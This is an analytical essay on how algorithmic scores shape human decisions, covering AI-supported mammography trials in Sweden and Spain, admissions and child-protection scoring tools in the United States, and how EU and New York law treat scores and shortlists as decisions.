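The procedure removed 920 readings per 1,000 women but changed the number of recalls by only 1.5 per 1,000. A second reading affects the outcome only if it leads to a different decision from the first. About 98% of women in each group were not recalled, and for most women a second reading would have confirmed that nothing suspicious was visible.

As in other randomised trials, the figure of 1.5 is a net difference, so more decisions may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At most, about 40 decisions per 1,000 could have changed, if the two procedures recalled entirely different women. This maximum is less than a twentieth of the number of readings removed.

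The 1.4 extra cancers and any change in recalls are results of the whole procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of removing 920 readings. The program that removed second readers also gave the remaining reader a score and, for some images, marks to look at. The number of readings measures only how much human work the algorithm reallocated.

Screening found cancer in about 75 more women in the AI group than in the double-reading group. The people who chose the program and set the cut-off at 10 influenced this good result, and they would also share responsibility if detection had fallen. An overall gain can still include losses for some women. If second readers would have caught 20 cancers that the single reader missed, the rest of the procedure must have added about 95 to produce a net gain of 75. Those 20 women would have been worse off, even though the procedure was better on average.

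### Sorting, scores and marks

Randomisation made the two groups alike in everything except how radiologists read the images, so the difference in detection measures the total effect of the AI procedure. Under that procedure, most second readings were dropped, and radiologists saw the risk score, saw marks on suspicious areas and were instructed to recall women with extra-high scores. About 400 women received the other group's procedure for technical reasons. Otherwise, all four parts applied to everyone in the AI group and none to the standard group.

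The researchers would have needed more groups to separate the effects of the parts. The table shows cancers found per 1,000 women in a simplified trial with four groups. The 5.0 and 6.4 come from MASAI, and the other two figures are invented.

| | No scores or marks shown | Scores and marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Second reader only for high scores | 4.5 | 6.4 |

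In this example, sorting lowers detection by 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women when readers have no help, but by only 0.1 when they see the scores and marks. The scores and marks add 1.5 if everyone has two readers and 1.9 if most women have one. So even the four-group trial would not give a single figure for how much the scores and marks contribute, because their effect depends on whether a second reader is there to catch what the first one misses. Many other combinations would also fit the only two figures available, 5.0 and 6.4.

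The sorting never gave an image more readers than it would have had under the old procedure, so by itself it could hardly have increased detection, unless radiologists read better when they had fewer images to get through. Most of the gain probably came from what the program showed them. Hernström and colleagues hoped that the scores would introduce a "beneficial bias", making readers less ready to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones.

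They also discuss an earlier Spanish study in which two readers with AI support read every image. Cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 without any sorting, although the comparison was with women screened in the past. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI to a single reader raised detection by only 4% to 5% over double reading. The studies used different programs and presented the results to radiologists in different ways.

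In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto that the team is running the same algorithm on the standard group's images. This will show whether readers who saw the scores made fewer false alarms on low-risk images and missed fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Two readers also examined each of the standard group's images, so the researchers could take the images the program would have given to a single reader and count the cancers that only one of the two noticed. That would give an estimate of how many cancers sorting would miss without marks to compensate. It would not separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks, since readers of intermediate and high-risk images had both.

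### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would never notice them. Finding one is *overdiagnosis*, which leads to treatment with no benefit. When a procedure finds more cancers, the extra ones may be of this kind. In MASAI, the AI group had 51% more *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

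Hernström and colleagues reply that low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which worry critics most, did not increase, with three in each group. Of the 21 additional ductal in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a harmless cancer would usually also be small and confined to the breast.

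The interval cancers are a better test. If the AI procedure only brings diagnoses forward, the extra cancers found at screening should be offset by fewer cancers later. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The table adds these to the cancers found at screening. "Faster-growing" here means invasive types other than luminal A, which has a better prognosis.

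| Cancers found at screening + interval cancers | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-growing invasive | 77 + 59 = 136 | 98 + 43 = 141 |
| Other invasive | 140 + 30 = 170 | 172 + 32 = 204 |
| In situ | 45 + 4 = 49 | 68 + 7 = 75 |
| All | 262 + 93 = 355 | 338 + 82 = 420 |

The two groups had almost the same total number of faster-growing cancers, but more of them were found at screening in the AI group, as should happen with earlier detection. For the other types, the AI group had 60 more cancers in total and no fewer interval cancers. Some of the 60 may be due to chance. The others are either cancers that a later screening would have found or cancers that would never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish between them.

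The same uncertainty affects *sensitivity*, the share of all these cancers that screening found. Gommers and colleagues report that it was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Harmless cancers raise this figure too, because they add to the cancers found at screening but never turn up later. If all 65 of the additional cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9%. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI procedure mostly found cancers early.

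### Other readers and other programmes

The results may also depend on who reads the images. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience. They were told to recall women with extra-high scores by default, but recalled only 38.9% of them. Even so, women with these scores accounted for about 23% of the recalls in the AI group while making up 1.2% of its members. Less confident readers might follow the program more often and recall many more healthy women, or they might read low-scoring images with too little care.

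The trial tested the procedure in routine work, with readers who could see the scores, and false positives barely rose. This shows that experienced Swedish radiologists can resist bad warnings. It provides little evidence about beginners, or about people who have used the program for ten years and lost the habit of reading without it.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, raised the concern that the trial took place in only one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The trial's recall rate of about 2% is low by international standards, so a programme that recalls 5% of women might get a different balance of cancers detected and false alarms. The researchers also did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the local target population has an immigrant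 background.

In reply, supporters can point to two studies elsewhere, cited by the European panel, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Neither used random assignment, so their results are more open to other explanations, such as changes in who came for screening. England is now preparing a much larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

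### Leaving low-risk images unread

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by testing a procedure in which nobody reads the low-risk images. It used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, only images with a score above 7 would go to radiologists, two of whom would read each image with AI support. The procedure treats the rest as normal.

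The researchers applied both this procedure and standard double reading to the images of all 31,301 women, so no participant depended on the algorithm alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI procedure raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

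Using both procedures on each woman shows whose results differed between them, which MASAI could not show. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the program's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports 54 cancers that the standard procedure missed and 11 that the AI procedure missed. On these figures, the choice of procedure decided whether screening found the cancer of at least 65 women, or about two per 1,000. The counts imply a net gain of 43 cancers from the AI procedure, but the detection rates imply about 30. The 11 may include only cancers in images that no radiologist would have read, and leave out others that radiologists in the AI procedure overlooked.

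Leaving aside consensus meetings, the Córdoba procedure would need about 730 readings per 1,000 women, a modest saving compared with the roughly 1,080 that MASAI's AI procedure needed. But the number of excluded cases would rise from zero to about 640 per 1,000. The algorithm would supply about 1.5 of the 4.2 bits of narrowing from all the women to those recalled, a selection share of roughly a third.

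No reader would be able to overrule a low score for those 640 women. In MASAI's AI group, 15% of recalls followed symptoms that women had reported, so a programme using the Córdoba procedure would also need someone to act on reported symptoms when no one reads the images. ScreenPoint Medical says that regulators in the United States and Europe have approved Transpara only as an aid to physicians who read the images, which does not cover leaving images unread.

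## Scores shown for every case in college admissions and child protection

A selective American university and several American child-protection agencies use algorithms more cautiously than the Córdoba trial did. Their staff consider every case and see a score beside it. No case is excluded, so the algorithm's selection share is zero, and it can influence decisions only through the score's effect on the staff who read it.

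### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues ran their experiment at a university that no longer required test results and was receiving more applications. The university gave admissions officers a program that predicted each applicant's chance of admission, to help them decide where to spend their time. The program was trained on the university's past decisions, using grades, courses, essays, activities and personal background. Officers saw each prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest chance. They could use it to read promising applications earlier or to look again at any they might have missed, but the program did not admit or reject anyone.

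The researchers wanted to know whether a score that is high by chance helps an applicant. They could not raise some scores and lower others, because that would have harmed real people. They built two models by the same method, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different deciles to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of two deciles where they disagreed. For each application, officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. The experiment therefore compares one model with another and has no group without a score.

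*Algorithmic sensitivity* is the average effect on the outcome of showing the more favourable score instead of the less favourable one for the same person:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

H is the higher of an applicant's two scores and L is the lower. Y(H) is 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw H, and 0 otherwise. Y(L) is the same for L, and E is the average over all applicants on whom the models disagree. If the university would admit 50 of 1,000 of these applicants after officers saw their higher scores, and 40 after officers saw their lower scores, AS is 0.01, or one percentage point.

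The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated sensitivity of admission to the score shown is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude that admissions hardly depended on which score officers saw.

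The plausible range runs from −0.2 to 1.1 points, which is wide for a university that admits so few people. An effect at the top of the range would raise these applicants' chances by more than a quarter. Still, the result makes it unlikely that officers based their decisions on the score alone. If they had, and the chance of admission rose evenly from 1% in the lowest decile to 10% in the highest, which gives roughly the right overall rate, the sensitivity would be about two points, well outside the range. The result is consistent with officers giving the score a modest weight.

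If the score mattered, its effect should also grow with the gap between the two models. Some of the differences the paper reports for these subgroups have the opposite sign from the differences calculated from its admission rates, so the table uses the rates.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
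| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 deciles | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 6 deciles | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The differences at three and five deciles run in opposite directions, and both are hard to attribute to chance, although only about a dozen of the 462 people in the five-decile group were admitted. There is no obvious reason for officers to favour the higher score in one group and the lower score in the other. The subgroup results make the finding of no effect less clear than the average suggests, but they don't show that officers followed the score.

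A small effect may mean that officers paid little attention to the score, or that they used it but treated a decile or two as too small a difference to matter. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which is right. They point out that the officers were experienced and had recommendation letters the models lacked, and that the university had presented the score as a rough guide. The models also disagreed most in the middle of the range, where the university admits few people whatever their score.

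### Without the score, or with a cut-off

Since all officers saw a score, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. The two models shared a method and much of their training data, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. If both models scored applicants from small rural schools too low and officers trusted the scores, the university would admit too few of these applicants in both groups, and the estimated sensitivity would still be zero. Testing for this would require a third group of applications with no score.

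The experiment also did not test using the score as a cut-off. Suppose the university had told officers to read only deciles 6 to 10. This would halve the pool, which is one of the 4.2 bits of narrowing from all applicants to those admitted. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.75, so if the scores were roughly normal, the models would put about 23% of applicants, or 4,500 people, in different halves. Each model would let through about 2,250 people whom the other would exclude. If the university would admit 4% of each group, about 90 people would lose a place because of which model it chose, and they would be a different 90 under the other model. Officers could not prevent this even if they ignored the scores they saw.

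### The hotline in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, people report suspected child abuse or neglect to a hotline. A call worker gathers information and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. A supervisor makes the final decision. An algorithm advises the hotline staff, but they decide which families investigators visit. The studies of the hotline leave out reports that the law requires to be investigated, such as those of sexual abuse, because staff had no choice about them.

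The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its first version had two models, one predicting whether somebody would report the child again within two years and the other whether the county would remove the child from home in that time. Each model scored every child in the family from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest of these scores. The county's human services department writes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predict only removal, because a high score for a repeat report could reflect things other than serious abuse.

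Taking the highest number makes high scores common. The range the tool labelled high risk, 15 to 20, covers six of the twenty steps, so a single model would place about 30% of children in it. In the county's records, about 58% of children fell into that range.

The tool also set a default. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still reject the report after documenting the reasons.

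*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the launch. Staff screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the tool was in use, and 71% afterwards. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many families as it could. It therefore investigated more families with the highest scores and fewer with low and moderate scores. The rise came in the month of the launch and the researchers found no other change in policy, though the county might have changed in other ways at the same time. They could not separate the effect of the score from that of the default.

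Staff overrode the default by screening out 34% of the reports that carried the mandatory label. In another analysis, which covered a longer period and used recalculated scores, the rate was 21%. Neither figure measures the effect of the label, since staff were already screening out 42% of such reports before it existed.

### Scores that were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a fault in the database queries fed the tool incorrect zeros for some facts about families, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions.

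When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation, however low their displayed score. Staff were less successful at catching labels shown by mistake. They screened in 57% of the families who had one, compared with 66% of all families with the label.

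Staff could have made these decisions without noticing an error. They had the caller's account and could look up the county's original records, which the fault had not affected, so they may have formed their own view of each family and given the score little weight. The recalculation could also explain part of the pattern, because it used later versions of the records, in which, for example, a different adult might be listed as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low in the cases that staff had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such updates mattered much less than the fault.

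The staff had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. People hired later might depend on it more, so any protection this experience gives may weaken as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool.

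### The racial gap with and without staff

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions staff made with the tool's help to a hypothetical rule that, without staff involvement, screens in every family with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the staff's decisions.

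The county later sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
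| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Corrected data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Corrected data: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The fall in the gap from 20 points to 9 measures the staff's influence, because it compares their decisions with a rule that involves no staff. The county never used that rule and says it does not intend to automate these decisions. Measuring the tool's influence requires comparing staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed between those periods, from 7.8 points to 7.1.

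The size of the rule's gap also depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because the rule would then screen in about as many children as the staff did, but in the corrected data the rule would screen in 58% and the staff screened in about 47%. In the original study, the staff had a smaller gap than the rule at every cut-off from 10 to 20, but the rule's gap was nearly at its largest at 15.

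When the researchers watched and interviewed staff in 2021, they found that staff weighed the whole report and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. Staff also screened out some white children whom the rule would have screened in, so they were not simply correcting the score in one direction. A smaller gap between groups is not always better, because one group may have greater need of protection. In the first analysis, the score alone predicted later removals and repeat reports better than staff did, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff did better, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

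### A trial in Colorado

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a score improves decisions in a large Colorado county. (The paper is unrelated to the similarly named study of AI job interviews.) Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal from home. For the other families, they worked as before. The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation, and a high score did not set a default decision. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

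The tool seems to have had no effect by either of two measures. Teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and they were no more likely to screen in high-scoring children when they could see it.

Grimon and Mills, however, found some evidence in hospital records that children came to less harm when teams could see the score. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower among these children. Chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly less than one time in twenty. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the evidence for that result alone is a little weaker. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

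The number of investigations didn't change, so the benefit probably came from investigating different children. With the score available, the children whom teams left alone came to somewhat less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Changes in both directions had cancelled out in the total, as they did with cash bail in Dane County.

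It is less clear how a score can improve decisions that don't follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the new allegation. There is some support for this in the meeting notes, where teams with the score mentioned custody or other children in the family about four percentage points more often and referred more to what had changed. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the effect was only just statistically significant, so another trial would be valuable.

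The racial results are even more tentative, because the study included only 170 Black children, spread across both groups and all scores. Among children with low scores, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children than other children. With the tool, the difference nearly disappeared.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The other trial, of similar size, also found benefits, although decisions in it did not move with the score.

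### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Transcripts can show what people say when a score appears, which statistics on decisions can't. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to a score from 1 to 20. These teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score.

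When a very high or very low score agreed with their own judgment, the caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. They disregarded middle scores, such as an 8 or a 12, because these didn't help them decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the caseworkers talked only about the score.

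When the score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained it away. They said that it reflected old problems the agency had already investigated, that it gave too much weight to a parent's drinking or, correctly, that it did not account for the latest incident. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider a child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse led the team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family.

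Comparing the team's decision with its own view minutes earlier is a very direct way to measure whether the score changed the decision. It would miss any effect that came before the score appeared, for example if teams discussed a case differently because they expected a high score. Caseworkers did sometimes guess the score in advance. The tool was also new, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

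The timing of the score may explain some of the contrast with Grimon and Mills. The teams in that study opened the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, so it could affect their discussion. In Douglas County, people saw the score when they already had a position to defend. No one has tested this explanation by varying the order within one agency.

### Does human review remove the algorithm's influence?

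Organisations often defend a scoring system by saying that a person makes every decision, so the algorithm does not determine the outcome. If this is to mean that the algorithm has no influence, four things must be true:

- A person looks at every case.
- That person has information about it besides the score.
- Rejecting the score costs the person little.
- The person would decide the same way with a different score, or with none.

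Admissions officers and hotline staff largely meet the conditions about access, information and freedom. They see every case in which they have a choice, and they have letters or a caller's account that the score leaves out. An admissions officer can ignore a decile without explaining why. In Allegheny, rejecting the mandatory label requires a supervisor and a written reason, which is a moderate obstacle.

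Only the condition about unchanged decisions fails. It roughly fits Douglas County, and it may fit the choice between two models in admissions. It doesn't fit Allegheny, where far more high-scoring families were investigated after the launch, or the trials in Colorado and Northampton. It also doesn't fit the hiring experiment in which people could see every CV and still mostly followed biased advice. Human review therefore doesn't remove the algorithm's influence, even when a person reads everything. That influence isn't necessarily a fault. An agency would have no reason to pay for a score that never influenced its staff, and in Colorado the influence seems to have protected children.

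Human reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases they see. Suppose Allegheny had used the score as a filter during the database fault and shown staff only the reports with scores of 15 or more. Some families who should have had a score of at least 18 had a displayed score well below 15. Staff actually screened in most of these families, but with the filter they would never have opened the reports. Their knowledge, experience and freedom to disagree with the score could not have helped those families.

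The same filter would have limited what staff could do about the racial gap. According to the corrected data, it would have passed on the reports of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Staff could have narrowed the gap by screening out more Black children, but could not have screened in white children whose reports the filter had withheld. The county could still truthfully have said that a person made every decision to investigate.

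## When the law treats a score or shortlist as a decision

People in the European Union have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation can stay outside this rule by having a person make the decision, so it matters whether a score or shortlist can itself count as a decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that sells credit scores to lenders and other businesses.

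### A refused loan in Germany

A lender refused a woman, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

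OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article protects a person against any decision "based solely on automated processing" that "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

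An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. People subject to these decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which OQ wanted from SCHUFA.

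### Why the score counted as a decision

The CJEU reached its answer in five steps:

1. Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.
2. "Decision" is a broad term. The GDPR does not define it, but its preamble says that it may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is broad enough to include calculating a credit score.
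3. SCHUFA calculates the score automatically from personal data, which satisfies the second condition.
4. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
5. Where a score plays such a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

At the third step, the Court considered whether a person had taken part in calculating the score, not in refusing the loan. A bank employee may have opened OQ's file and signed the letter, but she did not help to produce the score. Her conduct matters only at the fourth step, where it counts against SCHUFA if she follows the score closely.

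The Court also supported this reading by pointing to the purpose of Article 22. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, which the Court called a "lacuna in legal protection".

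This argument is strongest when one company calculates the score and another uses it. A bank with its own scoring model knows how the model works, so the problem of missing information does not arise. The bank could still claim that an employee made the decision, but the Court's broad definition of "decision" would presumably defeat that defence too.

Under the CJEU's ruling, producing a score on which lenders rely strongly is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided an exception. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed doubt that it did, because the German statute regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them.

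### How much reliance is enough

The CJEU's test is whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score. That phrase comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, not from Article 22, and the CJEU did not attach a percentage to it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* likewise notes that the result depends mainly on how lenders behave.

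SCHUFA may send the same score to two banks, one that refuses everyone below a certain number and another that treats the score as one factor among many. Producing the score would be a decision in the first case but perhaps not in the second, even though SCHUFA did the same thing in both. An applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot tell which kind of bank she dealt with.

Even the bank's records may not show how much the score affected its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. If its staff would have refused 900 of them on their incomes and debts alone, the score added 50 refusals. If they would have refused only 300, it added 650. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, so agreement with a score is weak evidence of its effect, as in the Dane County trial.

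The CJEU did not require a comparison with the decision that a careful reading of the file would have produced, and there is a reasonable case for leaving that comparison out. A bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off without reading their files relies on the score completely, even if a careful reading would have led to the same refusals. Only a computer has evaluated those applicants. Reliance concerns how the bank reached its decision, which is a separate question from whether the outcome would have changed. A court can look for evidence of reliance in the bank's instructions to staff, the time staff spend on each file and the number of loans they have ever granted below the cut-off.

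### Explanations and a proposed amendment

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling strengthens the right that OQ was trying to use, but the Court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

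In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package that would simplify several digital laws. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated its own draft on 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft appears to drop the change to Article 22.

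### The 990 people who missed the shortlist

In the earlier hiring example, an algorithm scores 1,000 applicants and shortlists ten, and a manager reads those ten applications and hires one person. The employer can truthfully say that the manager made the hiring decision. She considered all ten shortlisted applicants, so their outcomes don't rest solely on automated processing.

The other 990 applicants were also rejected, and no person considered any of them. If each rejection is a decision of its own, it meets Article 22's second condition more plainly than OQ's refusal did, because a bank employee was at least involved in OQ's case. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The same hiring process can therefore involve a human decision about the person hired and, probably, a solely automated one about the applicant ranked 400th.

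The preamble treats automatic rejection as significant in itself. An employer could object that the filter barely affected most of these people, since with one job and 1,000 applicants, the average applicant loses a one-in-a-thousand chance. But accepting that objection would excuse almost any filter for a popular job, and would give employers the most protection when they had rejected the most people.

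The employer could instead have a recruiter click a button to reject everyone below the cut-off. The SCHUFA judgment largely prevents employers from avoiding Article 22 this way. The recruiter formally rejects the 990 people, but she draws on the scores about as strongly as possible, so producing the scores is probably a decision under Article 22.

A ranking is harder to classify. Suppose the program only puts the 1,000 applications in order, and the manager stops after reading ten. The same 990 applications go unread, but the manager chose to stop and could have continued. One could argue that a low rank is a "measure" that significantly affects an applicant, as a low credit score does. The SCHUFA judgment supports that argument but does not settle it, and an applicant would need evidence of how far managers usually read.

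Even where Article 22 applies, an employer may have a good defence under its exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need fully automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. An employer with a thousand applications has a weaker case, since one person could read them in about 33 hours. If the exception does apply, each of the 990 rejected applicants can ask for a person to look at their case, so the employer saves the reading time only if few of them do.

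### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended use, so the classification doesn't depend on whether a particular applicant's rejection was automated. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system may qualify for this exemption if its purpose is "to perform a preparatory task to an assessment".

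The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work. A program that scores 1,000 people on their suitability for a job is therefore high-risk, even if it only draws up a shortlist of ten and a manager reads those applications carefully. A program that just converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exemption.

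These obligations were due to begin in August 2026. The EU separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus so that it could postpone the obligations before that date, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Parliament and the Council both entered the talks proposing December 2027 for recruitment systems. Their negotiators provisionally agreed new dates on 7 May, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Council had already promised to approve that position if it matched the agreed text (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

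One of the postponed duties requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This would usefully add to Article 22 for the 990 applicants, because people who do not know that a program filtered their applications are unlikely to contest the result.

### New York's "substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law counts screening candidates as an employment decision, so it can apply even when a manager makes the final choice.

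The city's rules narrowly define the whole phrase that includes "substantially assist." A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override conclusions drawn from other factors. The filter that cut 990 people meets the definition because the employer considered nothing else. If the employer gave equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating, the tool would not meet it. With three criteria, a tool whose score counted for 34% would meet it if the other two counted for 33% each. An employer can therefore move a tool in or out of the law by changing the weights slightly.

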